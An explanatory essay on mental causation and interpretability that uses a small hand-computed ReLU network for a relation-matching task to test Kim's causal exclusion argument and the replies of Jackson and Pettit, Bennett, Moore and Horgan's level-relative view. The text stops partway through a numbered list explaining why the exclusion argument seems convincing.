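# Causation at multiple levels of description and its use in interpreting neural networks

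## The question, and a small network described at two levels

People explain the same event by causes at very different levels of detail. For example, a program stopped because a list was empty, but also because certain memory cells held certain voltages. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether both can be real causes. Most of the debate is about minds, such as whether a belief can make an arm move if the firing of neurons is already enough to move it. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current language models. It matters in practice because researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside these networks) routinely claim that some feature or concept within a network caused an output.

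A neural network is a calculation that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, and they do not change in ordinary use. The weights and the input therefore determine every activation and the output. (A chatbot usually picks its next word at random, using probabilities that the network computes in this way.) What, then, does it add to say that a high-level variable such as "the first two inputs match" caused the output?

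Researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox here. Networks are closed, deterministic systems, and we can inspect every causal relation among their parts. A teacher can explain a network's behaviour by walking through the arithmetic, but this doesn't answer people's questions about whether the model is robust to a particular kind of input, treats all groups fairly, or is safe to deploy.

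A similar puzzle arises in brain science. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who can record and alter a brain's activity with unlimited precision, and ask what those scientists would still need to do to understand thought. Many authors have argued that they would still be far from good explanations. Such access is unrealistic for brains but close to normal for artificial networks, where the main limit is how much computation the tools need.

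All this is good reason to think that people need high-level descriptions, but not that high-level variables are causes. The average height of a school class is a useful number, but a student who hits their head on a door frame does so because of their own height, not the average. Someone could argue that "the first two inputs match" is likewise a useful summary of the activations, and that the activations are the only causes.

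### Levels, and what the low level already settles

A level of description is a set of variables or properties, and the regularities that hold among them, that someone can use to describe a system. A computer can be described at the level of bits in memory, where the regularities are those of the circuits, or at the level of assembly code, where they are those of the instructions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in a longer mathematical treatment of the subject, point out that the assembly-code description is less detailed than the hardware description but still fully precise, so a high-level description need not be vague.

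"High-level" and "low-level" refer only to how detailed a description is compared with another description of the same system. The more detailed description is the low-level one. For example, a description of a single activation is low-level compared with "the first two inputs match", but high-level compared with a description of the transistors in the chip that computes it.

Causal completeness is the claim that every low-level event that has a cause has a sufficient low-level cause. A sufficient cause is one that guarantees its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) states the claim for physics: "Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause." For example, one can trace an arm movement back through muscle and nerve without appealing to anything outside physics.

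This claim could be false of the physical world. Its defenders rely heavily on the fact that physicists have explained a great many events without ever needing to add a separate mental cause. Its critics point to chemistry, parts of contemporary physics, or people's experience of their own agency.

Completeness is less open to dispute for a neural network than for physics, because the people who built the network wrote down the function that gives each unit its value. It holds by construction as long as the machine runs the program correctly. A philosopher who wants to say that beliefs move arms can hope that physics turns out to be incomplete, but someone who argues for high-level causes in a network can't rely on a gap in the low-level description.

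Completeness guarantees that each event has a low-level cause, but it does not rule out other causes. An argument that low-level causes exclude high-level ones therefore needs a further premise about how many causes one event can have.

### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network small enough to compute by hand. Its task is to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" if they match in only one.

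The task comes from psychology, where Premack introduced a version of it in 1983. It has served as a test of abstract thought because it requires grasping a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, including children as young as two, though young children and chimpanzees need some explicit symbolic help. Pigeons have so far failed. Some researchers concluded that only a system that manipulates symbols could generalize properly on tasks of this kind, and that neural networks would not. The claim that something inside a system "registers that the first pair matches" was therefore a serious hypothesis about minds long before anyone applied it to a neural network.

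In the version here each object is a 0 or a 1, so an input is four digits, x1 to x4. The first pair is (x1, x2) and the second is (x3, x4). Every unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer has four units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, exactly one of the two is 1, and which one it is depends on which digit is larger. The units h3 and h4 do the same for the second pair. The second layer combines these results:

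- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
- g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
- g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

A single output unit follows:

- Y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above 0 counts as "no". The network has thirteen variables (four inputs, eight units in the two layers and one output), and the formulas above contain all the weights. Here are two complete runs.

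| | Input (1,0,0,0) | Input (1,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, second pair | differs, matches | differs, differs |
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| g1 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |
| g2 | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |
| g3, g4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Y | ReLU(1 − 0.99) = 0.01 | ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0 |
| Answer | no | yes |

The weights of −0.99 look odd. The sum g1 + g2 is 1 when exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so on these inputs it would be enough by itself. The other two terms subtract almost as much as g1 + g2 contributes when exactly one pair differs, which leaves a margin of 0.01 in favor of "no". With weights of exactly −1, the margin would vanish and the network would answer "yes" to every input.

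The minus signs are essential too. Readers may find the two weights printed without them in the paper, as 0.99, but that must be a slip, because with positive signs the input (1,0,0,1) would give Y = 1.98 and hence a wrong "no". This network simplifies a larger one that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built for three shapes instead of two digits. The larger network has the same design and subtracts both terms.

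The weights in this network are hand-picked to make the example readable. In an experiment in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a three-layer network of ReLU units learned the task through training, with lists of numbers representing the objects. Its internals are unlikely to match the layout above because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, training tends to spread information across many units in overlapping patterns, so that no small group of units compares the first pair. The toy network avoids that difficulty but still raises the philosophical question, which is as hard for thirteen variables as for billions.

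### The same network as a circuit

A person asked how to solve the task would probably not mention subtraction, but would say to check whether the first two are the same, whether the second two are the same, and then whether those two results agree. To describe this procedure in the same terms as the network, Geiger and colleagues write it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each that gives its value from the values of others. In a simple causal model of a thermostat, the room temperature and the dial setting are variables, and a function of those two gives a third variable, whether the heating is on.

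The model for the recipe has seven variables. A1 to A4 are the four inputs. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 if they differ, and C = 1 means "yes". Engineers call this function an XNOR gate, and the model consists of three of them. On the input (1,0,0,0), B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so C is 0. On (1,0,0,1), B1 and B2 are both 0, so C is 1.

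The network is also a causal model, with thirteen variables and the ReLU formulas as its functions, so the same device now has two causal models.

A function called a mapping translates the network's activations into values of the circuit's high-level variables. Each A takes the value of the corresponding x. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 have the same value, and B2 is 1 if h3 and h4 do. C is 1 if Y is 0 or less. The second layer, g1 to g4, has no counterpart in the circuit.

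Under this mapping the two models give the same answer on all sixteen possible inputs, "yes" on eight and "no" on eight. Checking this takes four cases, because the second layer receives only the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, each of which is 0 or 1.

Such a model is causal, rather than just a table of which values go together, because it also specifies what would happen under an intervention. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its function, from outside the system's ordinary working. For example, holding a thermometer's needle at 30 degrees is an intervention on the needle, and it doesn't make the room warmer. In the circuit, C is 1 when the input is (1,0,0,1). If we hold B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4. B1 is still 0, so C changes to 0 even though the four inputs are the same.

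In the circuit, then, B1 and B2 are both causes of C. But the device is a network, and whether facts about the circuit also hold for the network depends on how well the two models agree under interventions. The mathematical theory of this agreement is called causal abstraction.

### Two ways for the first pair to differ

The activations h1 and h2 completely determine the value of B1. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that there can be no difference at the high level without a difference at the low level. For example, if the memories of two computers match in every bit, the list is either empty in both or empty in neither.

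The dependence runs only one way, because B1 = 0 ("the first pair differs") can come about in two ways. The activations (h1, h2) are (1,0) if the first pair is (1,0), and (0,1) if it is (0,1). This is multiple realization, in which different low-level states can produce the same high-level state. Each of those low-level states is called a realizer of the high-level state. Other high-level states have far more realizers. An empty list can be stored at any of millions of places in a computer's memory, and people who share a belief surely don't share a pattern of neural firing.

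The two realizers, (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), produce different activations in the first layer but identical ones in the second. The first layer gives 1, 0, 0, 0 for the first input and 0, 1, 0, 0 for the second. The second layer receives h1 and h2 only as a sum, which is 1 for both inputs, so it gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and Y is 0.01 either way.

The network answers "no" to the input (1,0,0,0), and we can ask what caused that answer. An engineer can point to the first-layer activations, where h1 is 1 and the other three are 0. Given the weights, these activations are enough to produce Y = 0.01, and the engineer doesn't need to ask whether the first pair matches. B1 is not one of the thirteen variables, and no step of the calculation uses it.

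Another explanation is that the answer was "no" because the first pair differed while the second matched. This is also correct but incomplete, and it includes something that the remark about h1 misses. If the first pair had been (0,1), h1 would have been 0 and the answer would still have been "no", but if the first pair had matched, the answer would have been "yes".

B1 = 0 produces a "no" only in combination with B2 = 1. It also holds in the run on (1,0,0,1), where the answer is "yes". But h1 = 1 holds in both runs too, and it also produces a "no" only in combination with other conditions, so this can't disqualify B1 as a cause. The engineer's account is complete without mentioning B1. Is B1 = 0 nevertheless a cause of the network's answer, or is it only a name for whichever of two activation patterns caused it?

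## The argument that low-level causes leave no room for high-level ones

The best-known argument against causes like B1 is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument about minds, which he presented in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and revised in later work. Kim was arguing against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones but are still distinct from them. Many philosophers liked this view because it didn't require souls and still left psychology with its own causes. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim calls the view wishful thinking.

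Kim claims that physicalists can keep mental causes only if they stop treating mental properties as distinct from physical ones. He isn't trying to show that thoughts do nothing, and he points out that without mental causation there would be no knowledge or action, because perceiving something requires it to cause an experience, and reasoning requires one belief to cause another.

### The argument step by step

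Suppose someone looks at a clock and thinks "I'm late", and this thought makes them anxious. Call the thought M and the anxiety M*. The argument starts from the assumption that M causes M*.

The next premise is supervenience. The anxiety occurs because the person's brain is in a certain state, P*, and the earlier thought also has a physical base, P.

But if P* is enough for M*, then M* would be there whatever happened earlier, and it's hard to see what M contributed. Kim calls this Edwards's dictum, after Jonathan Edwards, a theologian who held that God creates the universe anew at every moment. Moore illustrates it with a cartoon in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*. The lines on one page determine that Bugs Bunny is eating a carrot, no matter what the previous frame looked like or who drew it. M can still cause M* if it does so by causing P*, just as someone who wants to change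 what the cartoon shows has to change the lines.

Completeness implies that P*, as a physical event with a cause, has a sufficient physical cause. The obvious candidate is P. P* then has two apparent causes, M and P. They would be a single cause if M were identical to P, but nonreductive physicalists deny that identity.

The last premise, the exclusion principle, is that an event with a sufficient cause at a given time has no other cause at that time, unless the event is overdetermined. Two assassins overdetermine a death if their bullets strike together and either would have killed. M and P are different because M must occur whenever P does, while either assassin could have acted without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for souls that act independently of the brain, critics find it an intolerable coincidence that two separate processes would converge every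 time anyone acts.

So either M or P is not a cause of P*. Kim stresses that the exclusion principle doesn't determine which. Completeness requires P* to have a physical cause, so P causes it and M does not. Since M could cause M* only by causing P*, it doesn't cause M* either.

The same steps apply to the small network when it answers "no" to the input (1,0,0,0).

| Step | Premise | In the network |
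|---|---|---|
| M seems to cause M* | High-level causation, granted at the start | B1 = 0 seems to cause C = 0 |
| M* occurs because P* does | Supervenience | C is 0 because Y is 0.01 |
| M must act by causing P* | Edwards's dictum | B1 = 0 must act by causing Y = 0.01 |
| P already suffices for P* | Completeness | First-layer activations 1, 0, 0, 0 suffice for Y = 0.01 |
| M and P are distinct | Multiple realization | B1 is also 0 when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1 |
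| M and P are not like two assassins | No overdetermination | B1 depends on h1 and h2 |
| M does not cause P* | Exclusion principle | B1 = 0 does not cause Y = 0.01 |

Supervenience, completeness and multiple realization clearly hold in the network, so anyone who wants to maintain that B1 is a cause has most reason to question Edwards's dictum and the exclusion principle.

Some philosophers attack the dictum. They say P* fixes M* at the same moment rather than causing it, so a principle about competing causes has no bearing on whether M also causes M*. Kim answers with a broader principle, that nothing owes its existence to two separate sources, causal or otherwise, though he later restated the argument without it. Moore calls the philosophers who rely on this objection autonomists. They hold that Marvin is sad because he believes his gecko died, but that he cries because of a physical process.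 Applied to the network, this view would be odd, because B1 could cause the answer "no" but not the 0.01 that makes the answer "no".

### Reduction, epiphenomenalism and a view in between

If the argument works, physicalists have to choose between reduction and epiphenomenalism. Reduction means that M is identical to P, so there is only one cause and the exclusion principle rules nothing out. Epiphenomenalism means that M is distinct from P but has no effects.

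Few philosophers are happy with epiphenomenalism about minds. *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates one objection with a machine that outputs random syllogisms, a million bad ones in a row and then, by luck, a valid one with true premises. The machine doesn't know the conclusion, because the premises didn't produce it. If beliefs had no effects, people would be in the same position. Epiphenomenalism about B1 is easier to accept, since nobody's agency depends on B1, but if it were true, a researcher who said that B1 caused the output would be wrong.

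Kim accepted reduction where he thought it was possible. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (Morris, 2022) describes him as starting from the fact that there are mental causes and concluding that the nonreductive view must be rejected. According to the bookseller Akademika's description of his 2005 book, Kim thought that beliefs and desires are reducible but that the felt qualities of experience are not, except for the similarities and differences among them. This is why he describes physicalism as only "near enough" to the truth in the book's title.

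Multiple realization is the obvious obstacle to reduction, since B1 = 0 has two realizers and can't be identical to both. David Lewis answered that a word such as "pain" can pick out one physical property in humans and another in some other creature. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, considers this the most plausible form of reduction. Similarly, "the first pair differs" could pick out the pattern (1,0) in h1 and h2 on one run and (0,1) on another. On each run it would then name a real cause, with exactly the causal powers of the activations.

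On Lewis's view, the two runs no longer share a cause, and an observer who says that the network answers "no" to (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0) for the same reason is pointing to a description that fits both. Kim himself worried, in a remark Moore quotes, that reduced mental causation looks like "a form of mental irrealism".

From the late 1980s onward, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a position between reduction and epiphenomenalism. They distinguish causally efficacious properties, which help produce an effect, from properties that are only causally relevant. A high-level property can be relevant because its presence ensures that some efficacious realizer is present. They call an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that events in the machine will produce a certain result but does not itself move any electrons.

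One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A few molecules broke the glass by hitting it hard enough. The boiling didn't break the glass directly, but it made it practically certain that some molecules would hit that hard. If those particular molecules had missed, others would have cracked the flask. Likewise, B1 = 0 ensures that either h1 or h2 is 1, and whichever one is 1 produces the "no".

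This explains why people find high-level explanations informative, since someone who knows only which molecules struck the glass doesn't know that the flask would have cracked anyway. But Jackson and Pettit accept Kim's main point, that the low-level causes produce the effect. Their view also makes it hard to say which level is efficacious. The activation h1 = 1 is high-level compared with the voltages in the chip and ensures only that some suitable pattern of voltages is present, so by the same reasoning it is causally relevant but not efficacious.

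### Would chemistry lose its causes as well?

Many critics reject Kim's argument because the exclusion principle is not specific to minds. If neural states exclude thoughts as causes, then chemical states should exclude neural ones, and atomic states should exclude chemical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists economics, geology and biology among the sciences whose causes could be excluded in the same way. If there is no lowest level, every level would lose its causal power to the one below it, and nothing would cause anything. An argument with that conclusion surely has a false premise.

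In the 1998 book, Kim replied that the critics confuse two relations. A thought and its neural realizer are both properties of the same person. The thought is a higher-order property, which means that having it consists in having some property or other that plays a certain role. A table and its molecules, by contrast, are objects of different sizes, and the table has properties that none of its molecules has. Kim calls such a property micro-based when it consists in the whole having certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. For example, a ten-kilogram table can move a scale to the ten-kilogram mark. No single molecule in it has that mass, so the causal power of the mass can't belong to any of the molecules instead.

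On this reply, many chemical properties keep their causal power. Being a water molecule, for example, is a micro-based property, because it consists in having two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded in a certain way. The reply is much less useful for defending B1. The pattern "h1 is 1 and h2 is 0" is a micro-based property of the pair of units, so it keeps its causal power. But having B1 = 0 means having either of two such patterns, and Kim's argument is about this kind of property.

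Critics can answer that although no single molecule moves the scale, the molecules together are enough to move it, whether or not we describe them as a table. Some metaphysicians have used this argument against ordinary objects. If atoms arranged in the shape of a baseball are enough to break a window, the baseball is not needed as a further cause. Kim can say that the ten-kilogram mass is identical to the molecules having their masses and being stuck together, so there is one cause under two descriptions. He also used such identities to answer the drainage worry, since causal power cannot drain from one level to the next if the causes at both levels are the same.

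This saves the causal powers of chemistry and biology, provided their properties reduce. Hearts and genes look like harder cases than water, because a heart is defined largely by what it does, and hearts can be made of different things. Kim would say of them what he says of beliefs, that each instance has only the causal powers of its realizer.

Neil Campbell defends the higher levels differently, arguing that the first stage of Kim's argument, which rests on Edwards's dictum, may not carry over to levels related as wholes and parts. If it doesn't, people who believe in such levels needn't worry about drainage, but he adds that this doesn't help nonreductive physicalists. The generalization objection has a similar limit, since it gives reason to doubt that Kim's premises are all true but doesn't show which one is false.

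### Bennett's test for overdetermination

Karen Bennett thinks the exclusion principle is the false premise. She is a causal compatibilist, so she thinks an event can have both a sufficient low-level cause and a distinct high-level cause. But she also thinks compatibilists have been too quick to say that M and P obviously don't compete because they are so closely related. If M and P are distinct, compatibilists still have to explain why they aren't like two assassins.

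Her explanation is a test. For two causes m and p to overdetermine an effect e, both of these statements must be true:

- If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
- If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

The conditionals must also be non-vacuously true. A conditional is vacuously true when its first half is impossible, as in "if seven were even, the window would have broken". Suppose Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock alone would break it. Then it's true that the window would have broken if Billy had thrown alone, and also true that it would have broken if Suzy had. If it took both rocks to break the window, both conditionals are false. If only Suzy's rock had any effect, only the conditional about Suzy throwing alone is true. If the two supposed causes are the same event under different descriptions, such as "Billy's throw"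 and "the throw that Suzy saw", both conditionals are vacuous because neither cause could occur without the other.

Bennett then applies the test to pain and the firing of C-fibers, philosophers' stock example of a neural basis for pain. The conditional to evaluate is that if the C-fibers had fired without the pain, the person's hand would still have jerked back from the stove. The result depends on how much the physical cause includes. If it includes all the surrounding conditions that make the firing a case of pain, a physicalist must say that this cause could not have occurred without pain, so the conditional is vacuous. If it includes only the firing, the C-fibers could have fired without pain, for example in a petri dish, but then no hand would have moved, so the conditional is false. Either way, the case fails a requirement for overdetermination.

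Dualists can't use this reply, because they think that only a contingent law links C-fibers to pain. For them, the smallest change that removes the pain violates that law slightly and leaves everything physical as it was. The hand would still jerk back, so the conditional is true. Dualists can welcome this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defense of dualism by Mills that uses the same two conditionals to argue that behavior is overdetermined.

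Martin Jones suggested a counterexample to the test. Billy stands closer to the victim than Suzy and doesn't want to be the only killer, so he waits a split second to make sure she has fired. If she hadn't, he would have fired into the air. The bullets arrive together and the death looks overdetermined, yet the victim would have lived if Billy had fired and Suzy had not. Bennett answers that the relevant cause is Billy's firing at the victim. If he had done that and Suzy had not fired, the victim would still have died. This seems right, though it means the test can give different results for different descriptions of what happened.

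The small network shows the same sensitivity. Let m be B1 = 0, let p be the pattern (1,0) in h1 and h2, and let the second pair match. If m had occurred without p, the pattern would have been (0,1) and the answer would still have been "no". The other conditional, about p occurring without m, is vacuous because (1,0) is one of the two ways for B1 to be 0. So m and p don't overdetermine the answer.

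If p is instead just h1 = 1, then h1 could be 1 without B1 being 0 only if h2 were also 1. No input produces this, but someone could set h2 to 1 from outside. Y would then be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the answer would still be "no". Both conditionals are then non-vacuously true, so the test no longer rules out overdetermination. It doesn't establish overdetermination either, since Bennett offers the conditionals only as a necessary condition.

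### Moore's rejoinder, and what kind of causation is at stake

*Mental causation, compatibilism and counterfactuals* (Moore, 2020) discusses compatibilists who argue that the physical cause is sufficient for the behavior and also necessitates the mental cause, so the behavior has both causes. Critics of exclusion need more than necessitation to establish a mental cause, because a sufficient cause necessitates many things that cause nothing. For example, h1 = 1 necessitates that either h1 is 1 or today is Tuesday, and nobody would list this as a cause.

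M's dependence on P may even count against M being a cause. The exclusion principle makes an exception for overdetermination, which requires two independent causes. In his paper on autonomy, Moore points out that M is not independent of P, so the exception doesn't apply. On this reading, by showing that M and P are unlike two assassins, Bennett rules out the only way both could be causes.

Bennett can reply that excluding M because it isn't an independent cause assumes the exclusion principle, which she denies. But she acknowledges that she hasn't shown that mental events cause anything, only that if they do, their effects aren't overdetermined in the way a death by firing squad is. Moore is right that compatibilists need some further reason to count M as a cause.

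A theory of causation might supply that reason. Kim thinks of causation as production, in which an effect owes its existence to its cause. He regards this as stronger than counterfactual dependence, where the effect merely wouldn't have happened without the cause. Bennett rejects the suggestion, sometimes made, that the exclusion problem disappears once we think of causation as dependence. All dependence theorists still want to allow for firing squads, so they too need to explain why M and P are different, which requires looking at how M and P are related.

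She accepts that dependence could still help to show that M is a cause in the first place. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) complains that compatibilists have often defended their view without an independently justified theory of causation. Some compatibilists now start from the idea that a cause is what makes the difference to its effect, while Terry Horgan rejects the exclusion principle because he thinks causal claims are made relative to a level.

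## Horgan's view: causal claims are made relative to a level

Terry Horgan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thinks that whether a property is a cause depends on the level at which someone is asking. He compares this to time zones, where the time depends on the place, such as London or Tokyo. In his view, asking whether mental properties are causes without fixing a level is the same kind of mistake as asking what time it is on Earth.

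The view goes back to a question Horgan raised in *Mental quausation* (1989), whose title joins "causation" to "qua", Latin for "as". If every mental event is also a brain event, then mental events have effects, because brain events do. But the thought "I'm late" might have its effects only as a brain event, and the fact that it is about being late might contribute nothing. Horgan wanted to show that mental events also have effects as mental events.

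He worked on the answer through the 1990s and stated it in full in *Causal compatibilism and the exclusion problem* (2001). He restated it in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, a chapter for a volume in Kim's honor.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

Horgan presents the exclusion problem as five claims. Each is believable by itself, but together they are inconsistent, so everyone has to deny at least one.

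| Claim | Who denies it | The same claim about the small network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics is causally closed | Dualists who think that minds change what happens in the brain | The inputs and weights determine every activation |
| 2. People have mental properties | Eliminativists, who think that there are no beliefs or pains | B1 has a value on every run |
| 3. Mental properties are causal | Epiphenomenalists | B1 is a cause |
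| 4. Mental properties are not identical to physical causal properties | Reductionists | B1 = 0 is not identical to any one pattern of activations |
| 5. If physics is causally closed, only physical properties are causal | Causal compatibilists | If the activations suffice, only activations are causes |

Claims 1 and 5 together imply that every causal property is physical. By claim 3, mental properties are causal, so they would have to be physical causal properties, which contradicts claim 4. Claim 2 is needed because Horgan reads claims 3 and 4 as describing what mental properties are like if there are any, so someone who thought that nobody had a mind could accept both without contradiction.

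Closure is Horgan's name for completeness at the level of physics, and he adds that nothing ever violates the laws of physics.

By "physical" he means the kind of property that appears in fundamental physics, which makes claim 5 very strong. The firing of a neuron and the activation of a unit in a network do not appear there, so anyone who accepts claims 1 and 5 must either identify them with properties that do or stop calling them causes.

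Horgan keeps the first four claims and denies the fifth. Since anyone can escape an inconsistency by dropping the claim they like least, he also has to explain how a property can be causal when there is already a sufficient physical cause, and why so many people find claim 5 believable.

### Patterns of dependence

Horgan starts with what makes a property relevant to an effect. Suppose someone throws a heavy red brick at a thin window and the window breaks. Heavy red bricks break thin windows when people throw them hard enough, and this holds even for bricks that nobody has thrown yet. But the brick's color has nothing to do with the window breaking. So the color isn't relevant just because the brick caused the breaking and a reliable generalization about red bricks covers the case.

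For Horgan, the property must also fit into a rich pattern of counterfactual dependence, meaning a pattern in how the effect would have differed if the property had been different. The brick's speed fits into such a pattern, because a slower brick might only have cracked the glass and a very slow one would have bounced off. The color doesn't, because a blue brick would have done the same damage.

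Horgan takes the laws of physics as his model. In Newton's physics, velocity is an infinite family of properties, one for each value it can have. A short law that mentions velocity covers the whole family, so it sums up an endless set of connected claims about what would happen, one for each specific choice of numbers.

Horgan thinks everyday psychology contains similar patterns, with the contents of beliefs and desires in place of numbers. If a person wants something and believes an action will bring it about, they will, other things being equal, take that action. For example, a party guest who wants a beer and believes there is one in the kitchen will go to the kitchen. If the guest had believed the beer was on the balcony, they would have gone there instead. The generalization is qualified by "other things being equal" because the guest might be in the middle of a conversation, but it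 still covers an enormous number of desires, beliefs and actions.

Horgan can use this to respond to Moore's complaint that a sufficient cause necessitates many things that cause nothing, such as the fact that either h1 is 1 or today is Tuesday. On a Wednesday, the network's answer to (1,0,0,0) depends on this fact in one way. If the fact hadn't held, h1 would have been 0, the first pair would have matched, and the answer would have been "yes". But on a Tuesday the fact holds whatever the value of h1, so the answer no longer depends on it. A single true counterfactual is therefore not enough for causation, and requiring a pattern of them helps rule out artificial causes like this one.

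B1 does better because, whatever the day, the answer is "yes" when B1 and B2 have the same value and "no" when they differ. This pattern covers only four combinations, so it is small compared with Newton's laws. Horgan asks for a "suitably rich" pattern, and people could reasonably disagree about whether four combinations are enough. The pattern for beliefs and desires is clearly much richer.

The corresponding pattern for the sting of a burn is less obvious. *Mental Causation* (Maslen, Horgan and Daly 2009), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Causation*, lists felt qualities among the supposed mental causes, along with beliefs, desires, emotions and the contents of beliefs. We can state a belief's content in a "that" clause and vary it, but a sting seems to have only a location, an intensity and a quality. These may be enough for a pattern, since a worse sting makes people pull away faster,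 but the comparison with Newton's laws is looser.

Horgan next claims that one event can belong to several patterns at different levels. When the guest walks to the kitchen, their leg movements depend on nerve signals, and where they go depends on what they believe about the beer. Neither pattern is an approximation of the other, and we can describe each without mentioning the other. Horgan mentions microphysics, neurobiology, larger-scale biology and psychology as levels where people can find such patterns.

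### Two cats and an unspoken setting

An epiphenomenalist could agree with almost everything so far, but say that only the patterns at the lowest level are causal, even though there are patterns at many levels. Horgan's answer depends on how the word "cause" works, and it uses an idea from David Lewis, who also defended a form of reduction about pain.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation to a game of baseball. He counted the runs, inning, half-inning, strikes, balls and outs as parts of the game's score, and correct play depends on that score. For example, a batter may walk to first base after four balls but not after three. A conversation also has a kind of score, which includes what the speakers are taking for granted, and whether a sentence is true can depend on that score.

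In one of Lewis's examples, the reader is in a room with him while his cat Bruce dashes madly about. Lewis says, "The cat is in the carton," and means Bruce, the most noticeable cat around. He then talks about his other cat, Albert, who lives in New Zealand with the Cresswells. At first he has to call Albert "our other cat" or "our New Zealand cat". But after a few sentences he can say that Miriam would be sad "if the cat went away" and mean Albert. The reference of "the cat" has changed, even though Bruce is still there and nobody has announced the change.

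"The cat is in the carton" and "the cat is in New Zealand" can therefore both be true at different points in the conversation. Someone who read the two sentences without the rest of the conversation would think they contradicted each other.

Lewis also noted that the score in a conversation, unlike the score in baseball, tends to change so that whatever people say becomes acceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't make it true that there were four. But if someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who didn't know that Fred had children will usually assume from then on that he does. Lewis calls the rules behind such changes rules of accommodation.

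Horgan thinks the score of a conversation about causes includes a level of description, which he calls the level-parameter. A causal claim is true if the right pattern of dependence exists at that level. People almost never say which level they mean, but their choice of words usually settles it. If someone asks why the guest went to the kitchen and is told that the guest wanted a beer, both speakers are talking at the level of psychology. A physiologist who asks how the guest's legs moved has set a different level, and "because the guest wanted a beer" would be a strange reply.

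Accommodation can't make just any causal claim true, because what people say may determine which patterns are relevant but doesn't create those patterns. Someone who mentions the color of the brick can bring colors into the conversation, but this doesn't make the breaking of the window depend on the brick's color.

This is why Horgan says that causation is both perspectival and objective. The interests of the people asking determine the level, but once they have fixed it, their opinions don't affect whether a property is a cause. Similarly, the time in Tokyo is relative to a time zone, but it is just as objective as the distance to Tokyo.

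Weslake makes a similar point about causal claims that are relative to a causal model. He argues that they are true because of what would really happen under the interventions the model represents, not because somebody drew up the model. He also suggests that X is a cause without qualification if there is at least one model in which X is a cause. Horgan could similarly say that a property is a cause if it is a cause at some level. The answer to "Are beliefs causes?" would then be yes. But he would have to give up the comparison with the time on Earth, since the question would no longer be incomplete.

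### What "both are causes" means

Compatibilists want to say that a thought, M, and its neural base, P, are both causes. On Horgan's view this claim needs care, because it's wrong to count the neural base as a further cause in a normal psychological conversation, or to count the thought as one in a normal conversation about neurons. He calls this double-counting.

The claim that M and P are both causes must therefore be shorthand for the claim that M is a cause at one setting of the level-parameter and P is a cause at another. Similarly, "it's both noon and nine in the evening" is false of any one place but makes sense as a remark about London and Tokyo.

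Overdetermination, by contrast, requires two causes at the same setting. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, a single conversation about people and guns covers both shots. Each shot has its own route to the victim, and a complete list of the causes of death would include both. The thought and its neural base don't have separate routes to the effect, and they are not both causes at any single setting. Horgan concludes that causes at different levels never overdetermine an effect in the way that two assassins do.

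Bennett reaches a similar result in a different way, but in the small network her test fails to rule out overdetermination by B1 = 0 and h1 = 1. Horgan doesn't need the test here, because h1 belongs to a description in terms of single activations and B1 to one in terms of matching pairs. The question of whether there are two causes or one therefore never arises at a single setting.

This is convenient, but it makes causal claims depend heavily on which level each variable belongs to. That is easy to tell in the small network. It would be much harder with causes such as stress, lack of sleep and low blood sugar, where someone could avoid an awkward case of overdetermination by declaring that two of the causes were at different levels. The requirement of a separate route helps to prevent this, since a person can be stressed without being short of sleep, and each can affect the person independently.

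### Why the exclusion argument still seems right

If "cause" has always worked this way, it's puzzling that people who use the word perfectly well find Kim's argument convincing. Horgan's explanation is that they overlook the level-parameter. The mistake can come about like this:

1. Every causal claim depends on a level-parameter, but speakers leave it unspoken.
2. Because they leave it unspoken, they can use the word "cause" correctly for a lifetime without noticing it.
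3. When philosophers ask whether a closed physics leaves room for mental causes, the vocabulary of physics tends to set the level to that of physics.
4. At that setting it's correct to list the physical causes and wrong to add the mental ones.
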